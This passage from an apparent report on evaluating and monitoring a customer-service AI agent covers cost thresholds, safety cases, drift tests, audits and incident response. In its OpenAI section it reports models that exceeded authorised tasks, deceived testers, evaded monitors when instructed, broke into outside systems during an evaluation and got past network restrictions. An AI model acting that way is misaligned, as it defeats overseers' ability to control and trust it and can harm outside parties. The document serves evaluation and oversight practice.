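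Reviewing only the complex cases would cost even less: $21,960 a month with the original mix and $27,840 with the changed mix. The agent gets 48 per cent of complex cases wrong, far above the break-even rate, and 10 per cent of simple ones, which is below it. Even if all five attackers disguised their claims as simple ones to avoid review, the total would be $31,810, less than either of the original choices. Staff would need to recognise complex cases on arrival, but the booking should show whether a case involves several connections or a voucher payment.

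### Two agents with the same average

A vendor might want to combine the agent's results into one score. The agent is right in 86.2 per cent of ordinary cases and 74.8 per cent of cases in the changed mix, and it resists 60.6 per cent of attackers who make 100 attempts. The average of these three figures is 73.9 per cent.

Another agent could have exactly the same average with scores of 91.2, 74.8 and 55.6 per cent. With the original mix and five attackers, it would cost $28,700 acting alone and $32,870 with review, so the airline should let it act alone, although the first agent needs review under the same conditions. This difference is lost in the average because it weights the scores equally, whereas five points of accuracy on ordinary cases save the airline $10,000 a month and five points of resistance to attackers save $1,250.

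Weighting the scores by cost would work only until the number of attackers or the mix of cases changed. The average also depends on how the vendor counts attacks. If the vendor reported resistance to a single attempt, which is 99.5 per cent, the first agent's average would rise to 86.8 per cent, which is higher than its accuracy on ordinary cases.

### Harms that expected cost leaves out

Expected cost is a poor guide to rare, severe harm. Suppose the agent could reveal a passenger's address to a violent former partner, and the airline estimated the cost at $1 million. If testers found no such disclosure in 3,000 cases, by the rule of three there could still be up to ten a month, so the expected cost could be anywhere from zero to $10 million. The airline cannot sensibly weigh a range that wide against a saving of $5,160. A certain loss of $1,000 also has the same expected cost as a one-in-a-thousand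 chance of losing $1 million, although a small organisation might survive losing $1,000 but not $1 million.

The estimate of five attackers a month is also weak, perhaps little better than a guess, because some fraud goes unnoticed. The number may also rise if the airline stops reviewing refunds, because fraudsters who hear that nobody checks them are likely to send more claims. But the airline doesn't need an exact figure. It only has to judge whether three or more attackers a month is likely, and if it can't rule that out, review is the safer choice.

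The $20 covers only the airline's losses. If the agent wrongly refuses a passenger's $300 claim and she gives up, she loses the money and the airline may lose nothing. Counting only the airline's costs could therefore favour an agent that refuses too many valid claims. If half of all errors were wrongful refusals that cost passengers $300 each, the average error would cost the airline and its passengers $170 together, and the break-even error rate would fall to about 2 per cent. Review would then be much cheaper at any error rate in the agent's interval, so whether the airline counts its passengers' losses affects the decision more than any further test would.

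### Limits, margins, stages and safety arguments

One way to deal with such harms is to set a fixed limit that no saving can outweigh. The airline already has one, since the agent fails outright if it sends money to a stranger's card. Such a limit protects passengers whose losses don't appear in the airline's accounts, and staff can apply it without arguing over how much money a disclosed address is worth. But the airline still has to decide and state how many trials without a violation it requires, or enforce the limit in the payment software.

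A safety margin leaves room for error between the test result and the point where the decision would change. For example, the airline could let the agent act alone only if the whole interval for its error rate is below 16.7 per cent. The agent would currently fail this test, so the airline would pay $5,160 a month for review that it probably doesn't need. A margin works well against sampling error, because testers can calculate how large that error is likely to be. It is less reliable against changes in conditions, since the shorter claim deadline alone cut the agent's accuracy by 14.4 points.

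In a staged release, the organisation gives a system more freedom step by step as results come in. The airline could let the agent settle 1,000 claims a month by itself, perhaps only small ones, and have staff review the rest. Even at an error rate of 18.9 per cent, this would cost only about $400 a month more than reviewing everything, and the airline would see how the agent deals with real passengers. However, 1,000 cases without a serious failure can't rule out one that happens once in 1,000 cases. A trial in May also wouldn't show how the agent copes with December storms, and fraudsters may wait until it can pay larger sums.

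A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions behind each. The airline might argue that the agent can settle simple claims alone because its error rate on them is below break-even, the software can pay only the original card, and staff can spot complex claims when they come in. Test results would support the first reason, and an inspection of the payment software would support the second.

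A safety case can combine evidence that can't be scored on a common scale, and a reader can see which claim has the least support. The people who want approval usually write the safety case, so it may be persuasive even when the evidence is weak. The airline should ask someone with no stake in the project to look for flaws in it.

These methods work best together. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a combination, with safety cases for research, use by employees and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains access to more of the outside world, the safety case has to depend more on the model's own good behaviour.

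### Tests for military buyers

The Department of Defense's guidebook says testers should be involved from the start of development, when developers can still change the design cheaply after a bad result. It describes testing as a continuous "campaign of learning" that supports decisions both before and after a purchase. It also says testers should check that a requirement is testable in principle and that a workable test programme exists for it. The airline's ban on payments to strangers is testable in principle, but testing it on random cases would hardly be workable, because at least 30,000 clean cases would be needed.

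Military buyers can also make their requirements too rigid. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) advises the US Air Force to avoid specifications that are too broad or too restrictive. It warns that the military could discard a system that performs better than expected because it missed a narrowly defined requirement. The committee prefers to link new AI products to existing operational needs, as the Pentagon's Project Maven did when it bought software to analyse drone video.

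In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies to propose a common harness and a method for building government benchmarks. The programme, MYSTIC DEPOT, is meant to test any vendor's system against government-defined criteria, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026). The harness has to simulate failing networks and run automated attacks, which covers two of the conditions that could change the airline's decision.

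The request also calls for experts to test the value of human review by assessing workload and performance with people alone, AI alone and the two together. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned*, quotes its requirement to find out whether teams do better than "either humans or AI alone". The airline could use this kind of comparison to replace its assumed 90 per cent catch rate with a measured one.

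The request asks for benchmarks with clear scoring criteria. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the request also asks for baselines established with open models. Peck reports that the results must make clear what counts as a good score and be in a form that decision makers can act on. Even if the harness works as planned, each programme will still have to decide how good a system must be for its own mission.

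Other governments' rules also leave this open. *Statement 28* of an Australian government standard requires agencies to test an AI system's reliability under stress and its response to faults and harmful inputs, but only recommends adversarial testing. It sets no pass mark for either. An agency in the airline's position could therefore comply without running the attack test, and would then let the agent act alone even though review would cost less.

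### What happens when people use the system

The airline's calculation assumes that review takes $3 worth of time and that passengers respond to the agent as they did in the test. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) argue that most published tests help least with such assumptions. They describe a "decision-maker's dilemma", in which leaders must interpret abstract scores without good evidence of what a system will do in their own organisation. For example, a report of an 11 per cent hallucination rate rarely makes clear what the percentage refers to, who was using the system or under what conditions.

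The proposed Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, plans to run large trials for sponsoring organisations so that each doesn't have to build its own. In a testing sandbox, panels of remote participants use commercial AI systems to work through realistic scenarios. The software logs whether they use or ignore the AI, how many steps they take, and whether they override it or return to their old way of working. The participants also report what happened, including any confusion or workarounds.

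A program runs the same scenarios with scripted conversations and no human participants. People and a judge model then label both sets of results with the same rubrics. The difference between the two sets shows how much of the system's performance depends on its users. Waters uses the term "user entropy" for the variety in how people phrase requests, interpret answers and adapt their work. The proposal is to measure this variety instead of removing it as noise.

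A metrics hub would turn the logs into six groups of indicators: how much people use a system, how it fits into their tasks, how well it serves different groups, warning signs of harm, value to the organisation, and longer-term effects on society. Schwartz and Waters give the example of a transport company that wants to know which steps in routing and customer notices can run without staff and which need a dispatcher's check. The airline is asking much the same question about refunds.

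The most useful indicators for the airline would be those for rework and the effort of checking the AI's output. If reviewers needed six minutes a case instead of three, the review cost might double to $6 and the break-even error rate would rise to 33.3 per cent. But FRAME is still developing its infrastructure, so the airline can't rely on it yet. Its participants will also work on stand-in tasks for a limited time, whereas a reviewer at the airline may check hundreds of refunds a day. The airline would answer its question more directly by running a trial with its own reviewers.

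### What OpenAI's test results triggered

Developers of the most capable models have to consider much larger harms, and OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show how one company responded to particular test results. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

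On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after early tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out this level for its Astra model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that lacked stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Acting as soon as a limit might have been crossed, before a firm result, provides a safety margin, as the airline would have if it kept reviewers until the whole interval was below break-even. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

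OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, partly because of these tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives as reasons for slowing down both the early evidence about Astra and an incident in July, when the company's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. According to the paper, the new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the work it monitors. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

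On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In tests led by experts, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser.

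Because of this result, OpenAI released the model in stages and limited what most users could do. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and defenders were to get wider access later. OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough, citing tests of misuse and of the model's own behaviour. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed cyber requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In tests modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did.

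Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may stop legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity, and that tasks run through OpenAI's programming interface will stop without asking the user. An airline that built its agent on Astra would need staff to take over any claims left unfinished.

| Date in 2026 | Test result | Decision |
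|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Critical cyber level not ruled out for Astra | Pause internal work that lacks stricter controls, and monitor all use as an agent |
| 1 September | Critical level reached | Limit advanced cyber functions to testers at first |
| 3 September | Astra better at staying in scope, but harder to monitor | Release the model with extra monitoring |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra less reliable about its scope and in reporting its actions | Shelve the October release |

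OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that the model was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to. The company released it anyway because it broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. That improvement is good evidence for release, but monitoring is how OpenAI would find out if the model's behaviour got worse.

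OpenAI shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had also become better at complex tasks and gave up on them less often, so an average of task completion and obedience might have stayed the same or risen.

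A Critical rating thus led to a limited release, while a model that fell short in following instructions was not released at all. This may be because a company can restrict most people's access to a dangerous capability, but a model that tends to exceed its instructions can do so in any task.

OpenAI made at least one decision in response to an incident rather than a test. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September.

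### Thresholds and judgement

The case for setting thresholds in advance is strongest when the decision maker stands to gain from a particular answer. OpenAI would profit from releasing Astra, and it carried out or commissioned the tests, judged the results and approved its own safeguards. It had published a definition of the Critical level nearly three years before the model's release, which made it harder for the company to play down what it found. Outside checks remain optional under the government framework for testing models before release described in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

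Thresholds can also make it easier for a laboratory to hold back when competitors might not. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes a proposal that all laboratories show their safeguards work before passing agreed thresholds. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that slows down alone can lose ground. But the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how to pass it, and laboratories can't commit to a threshold until someone settles those details.

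Even a published threshold requires judgement. The definition of the Critical level doesn't specify how many systems are "many" or how well protected a "hardened" system must be, which is partly why OpenAI needed experts as well as benchmark scores. The people who write thresholds also can't foresee every problem. After agents caused harm during an evaluation, long before any release, OpenAI said in August that it needed a broader approach than its existing framework. Judgement lets a company respond to a result that no rule covers, such as the fall in Astra's monitorability.

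Flexible judgement can catch a new danger, but it can just as easily excuse a bad result. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends gives a figure for the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI will hold its next model to the same one. Jain described safety and alignment as involving a trade-off, and commercial pressure could change how the company makes it.

The airline can get most of the benefit of both fixed rules and managers' judgement by using them for different things. It would commit in writing beforehand to reviewing every type of case with an error rate above 16.7 per cent, and to ending the trial after one payment to a stranger's card. Managers could add restrictions at any time, for instance if reviewers noticed a new kind of fraud. To relax a rule after seeing a bad result, they would have to give their reasons in writing and get approval from someone whose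 budget doesn't benefit from cutting reviewers.

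## Checking the system after release

Suppose the airline lets its refund agent settle all claims alone, which was the cheaper choice with the original mix of cases. (The airline's figures in this section are again invented.) That decision depends on tests of one version of the agent, with one mix of cases and one set of refund rules, and all three can change. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, evidence of robustness goes out of date when the live data, the model or the conditions of use change. They drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. The practitioners' comments led them to add another, on components that outside suppliers control. For the airline, those components include the model and the booking database.

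### Which tests to repeat

Repeating every test after every change would be too expensive. The airline can decide in advance which results each kind of change affects.

| Change | What to repeat | What probably still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New users or a new mix of cases | Reweight the old results, and test any type of case or language that the first test left out | Accuracy on each familiar type of case |
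| New refund rules | Work out the right answers to the old cases again, rerun them, and measure how quickly the agent adapts | Tests of whether the agent leaks addresses |
| New model version | All tests of the agent, including repeated runs, stated confidence and attacks, and the judge model's error rates | Tests of the payment software |
| Changed tool or data format | Cases that use the tool, tests with faults, and attacks that arrive through it | Results on cases that never use the tool |
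| New kind of attack | Attack tests, plus honest claims if engineers change a filter in response | Accuracy on ordinary cases, if the agent stays the same |

A new model version requires the most work because it can change any of the agent's behaviour. A reworded instruction can too, but the airline could start with a sample of each test and run the rest only if the results differ from before.

The airline knows when it changes its own rules, but without regular checks it may not notice that its passengers have started sending different claims or that a supplier has changed a component.

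### Monitoring the inputs

The easiest check is to compare incoming claims with those in the original test. A program can count claims by type, language or payment method within minutes, and nobody has to decide whether the agent handled them correctly.

A common statistical test for such counts is the chi-squared test. It compares the number of cases observed in each category with the number expected from the old shares:

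χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

The airline receives about 2,300 claims a week. If 10 per cent are normally complex, it expects 2,070 simple claims and 230 complex ones. Suppose that one week it gets 2,030 and 270. Then

χ² = 40² / 2,070 + 40² / 230 = 0.77 + 6.96 = 7.73.

If the mix of the two categories has not changed, χ² exceeds 3.84 in only 5 per cent of weeks, so the test signals drift. But with thousands of cases, the test detects changes too small to matter. Here the share of complex claims has risen only from 10 to 11.7 per cent, which would lower the agent's accuracy from 86.2 to about 85.5 per cent.

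A weekly test at the 5 per cent level also produces about 2.6 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. If the airline tested 20 unrelated properties of its claims every week, it would get at least one false alarm in 64 per cent of weeks, and staff would soon ignore all the alarms. A stricter level for each property, such as 0.25 per cent, would bring the rate back to roughly that of a single test.

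Claims from the same flight are not independent, which causes further false alarms. If each flight had ten claims, with a correlation of 0.3 in whether they were complex, the false alarm rate would be about 31 per cent instead of 5. Dividing χ² by 3.7, the usual multiplier for groups of this size and correlation, corrects this. It lowers the result for the week above to 2.09, which is no longer a sign of drift.

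A limit based on when the airline's best choice changes would be more useful than one based on statistical significance alone. Review becomes cheaper when complex cases exceed about 17.5 per cent, so the airline could investigate whenever their share passes 15 per cent.

Input monitoring cannot show whether the agent's answers are wrong. It would have missed the effect of the shorter claim deadline, because passengers sent the same claims as before.

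### Auditing 100 cases a week

Somebody has to grade the answers to find out whether they are wrong. Suppose staff grade a random sample of 100 of the week's cases and compare the share of valid outputs with the baseline of 86.2 per cent. The standard error is √(0.862 × 0.138 / 100) = 3.45 percentage points. The airline sets its alarm two standard errors below the baseline, at 79.3 per cent, so the alarm sounds if 79 or fewer outputs are valid.

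If the agent hasn't changed, a result falls more than two standard errors below the baseline in about 2.3 per cent of weeks. This means a false alarm about once a year. (An exact calculation with whole cases gives 3.1 per cent, or about three false alarms in two years.)

If accuracy falls to 74.8 per cent, as it would with 40 per cent complex cases, the standard error becomes 4.34 points. The alarm level is (79.3 − 74.8) / 4.34 = 1.04 standard errors above the new accuracy, so each weekly audit has about an 85 per cent chance of detecting the fall. The chance of missing it two weeks running is about 2 per cent.

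Smaller declines take longer to detect. At 83 per cent accuracy, just below the point where review becomes cheaper, the alarm would sound only about one week in six. This delay costs little because the two options cost nearly the same at that accuracy.

The baseline is a bigger weakness because the original estimate was imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from 81.1 to 91.3 per cent. If the agent's true accuracy had been 81.1 per cent from the start, the alarm would sound about one week in three even if the agent had not changed. After a few months, the airline should recalculate the baseline from the audits, provided it has first ruled out a real decline.

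Staff also can't tell the cause from an alarm alone. They should compare accuracy with earlier results, separately for simple and complex cases. If both are the same as before, the mix of cases has changed. If one has fallen, they need to look for a new rule, model or tool. Graders must also keep up with the rules, because if they and the agent both apply the old deadline, the audit will still show 86.2 per cent.

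### When the labels arrive late

The 85 per cent figure assumes that staff finish grading each week's sample by the end of that week. Sometimes they can't, for example when a partner airline takes a month to confirm a voucher's value.

If accuracy drops to 74.8 per cent at the start of a week, the agent mishandles about 260 more cases a week than before. When labels arrive promptly, the alarm takes 1.18 weeks on average, by which time the agent has made about 310 extra errors. If every label arrives four weeks late, the average number of extra errors rises to about 1,360. A month of storms could then be over before the alarm sounded, and the airline would introduce review when it no longer needed it.

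Measuring accuracy with only the labels that have arrived can be worse than waiting for the rest. Suppose 60 of the week's 100 sampled cases are simple and staff grade them at once, while the 40 complex ones wait for outside information. If 54 of the 60 are valid, the airline sees 90 per cent accuracy and may conclude that the agent has improved. But the share of valid outputs in the whole sample could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent, depending on the other 40.

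Input monitoring is most useful here because it needs no labels. If complex claims rose from 10 to 40 per cent of the total, the change would be obvious on the first day, when the airline would receive about 130 of them instead of 33. The airline could then reweight its old results and bring in reviewers before any new labels arrived.

### Records kept for another purpose

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that records collected for monitoring or legal compliance often can't support comparisons between systems. Their main example is automated driving, but the airline may face the same problem if it replaces an audit with the complaints, reversed payments and error logs it already has.

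Companies that tested automated cars on California's public roads had to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when automated driving ended and a person took over. Disengagements per mile are not a reliable way to rank the companies, because a company that tests on difficult streets will have more disengagements than one that tests on empty roads, and companies reported them in different ways. The reports also left out simulations, private roads and some testing outside California. The state's motor vehicle department doesn't present the reports as comparisons between companies, and it has since changed what companies must report, which makes comparisons over time difficult too.

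The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports. Some are incomplete or unverified, and several may describe the same crash. The counts also don't account for how far each company's cars drove, so a company with a large fleet of safe cars can have more crashes than one with a few dangerous cars.

A study of Waymo's driverless cars avoided this last problem by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles with estimates for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger evidence, but only for roads and conditions like those in the study. Waymo, which published the analysis itself, had detailed mileage data that outsiders lacked, but also an interest in the result. Severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

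As a remedy, the paper proposes an "evaluation contract", written before anyone interprets the data. It states the property being claimed, the number of opportunities for failure, the conditions covered, how events enter the records, and who controls the data and the comparison. The paper argues from one industry, and its authors have not tried the contract in practice. Still, the driving records clearly show how accurate data can support a wrong conclusion.

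Complaints to the airline have the same weaknesses. Suppose the agent draws 90 complaints from 10,000 cases while a team of clerks draws 60 from 5,000. The clerks have fewer complaints, but the agent has the lower rate, 0.9 per cent compared with 1.2. Even the rates are not comparable if the clerks get the harder claims. Passengers who receive too much money rarely complain, and some who are wrongly refused give up without complaining. Complaints can alert staff to a fault, but the random audit better measures how often faults occur.

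### Changes in a hosted model

If the agent's model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can change it without the airline doing anything. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* describes this risk for medical products, many of which rely on another company's AI that may change after the product's release. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the product's maker may know little about how the supplier's model works or what data it was trained on. Neither shows how often suppliers make such changes without notice. Customers have trouble telling for themselves, because a model's answers vary even when the model stays the same.

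The airline can separate ordinary variation from a real change by running the same 200 test cases every week. Suppose that about 10 results (5 per cent) differ from the first run even when the model hasn't changed. The standard deviation is √(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) = 3.1, so an alarm set at 17 or more differences would go off falsely about once a year. Unlike the audit, this check isn't affected by changes in passengers' claims. The airline needs to run the cases in a copy of its software and reset the memory each time, so that the agent can't learn them.

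A difference in results is a reason to repeat the tests for a new model version, even though some of the new answers may be better. The airline should also ask its supplier for a version that will not change and for notice before the supplier withdraws it.

### Medical devices that change as planned

If every improvement to an approved AI medical device needed a new application, makers might leave known faults in place. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for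 each.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that the FDA guidance explains when a change still needs a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the guidance is not legally enforceable.

An airline could write a similar plan for its agent. The plan could let engineers add new flight routes to the agent's instructions, as long as the agent then passed a fresh set of cases at the original pass mark. Letting the agent pay refunds to a different card would fall outside the plan and require a full new test.

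Such a plan works less well for a hosted model, because the device maker can't describe changes its supplier hasn't decided on yet. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about devices built on generative AI. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that makers may need to monitor the supplier's underlying model as well as their own. The discussion paper sets no requirements, but it discusses methods such as shadow deployment, in which a device runs on real cases without its output affecting patients. The airline could likewise run a new model on live claims for a week while the old one kept making the decisions.

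### Incident practices from October 2026

Some failures are so serious that they need a response before the next weekly average is calculated. On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though the practices may also apply to organisations that use such agents.

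The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions, such as unauthorised financial transactions, that compromise the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to such an incident. If the airline's refund agent tried on its own initiative to pay a stranger's card and the payment software blocked the payment, that would be a near-miss.

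The forged notice falls outside this definition. NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions that result from an attacker's instructions as instructed, so they would not regard the diverted refund as primarily a control incident. The airline's incident log should also include successful attacks and ordinary errors with serious consequences.

The ten practices cover five stages, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises in more detail.

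| Stage | Some of the recommended steps | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Limit the agent's access, and build a way to stop it quickly | Let it open only the booking in the claim, and give staff a switch that halts payments |
| Detect | Monitor its actions, and keep the monitors out of its reach | Alert staff when it tries to change a refund card |
| Respond | Stop it, preserve the evidence, and check similar agents | Save the logs before engineers change anything |
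| Recover | Rebuild from a verified version, and test the new controls before restarting | Replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | Tell affected parties, and meet legal duties to notify the government | Tell the passengers whose money or data was involved |

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". Under the practices, operators should notify organisations whose systems an agent has compromised and share timelines and transcripts with them, but an organisation attacked by an outside agent still needs its own plan because it can't rely on the operator to notice first.

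According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response and may add a section on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. That section would be closer to the airline's needs, because most of its agent's errors occur without an attacker and while the agent is within its limits.

### Turning an incident into a test case

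After an incident, the airline needs to know whether its fix works and whether a later change brings the fault back. Staff should save all the information the agent had: the passenger's messages and attachments, the booking, the results from its tools, its notes and its instructions. They should also record the model version, replace personal details with invented ones and write down the correct outcome.

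The next step is to run the case on the unrepaired agent and confirm that it still fails. One run may not be enough. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop found AI incidents hard to reproduce because a system's outputs can differ under similar conditions. If the fault occurs in one run in five, staff need 14 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. After the repair, 14 clean runs show only that the failure rate is probably below 20 per cent. By the rule of three, it would take about 300 clean runs to show that the rate is probably below 1 per cent.

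Replaying the recorded incident, as the October practices suggest, can show whether a new monitor would have stopped the agent's actions. It can't show what the repaired agent would do, because the recording is a fixed series of actions and the repaired agent may act differently from the first step onward.

If the agent misread 04/05 on one booking, a hasty repair might correct only that date. Someone other than the engineers should therefore write variants with other dates, wordings and ticket types, add some honest claims that resemble the incident, and hold back some of these cases for the final check.

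The new cases belong in a separate set that the agent must pass after every change. Staff chose these cases because the agent had failed on them, so adding them to the random sample would distort the estimate of the agent's average accuracy.
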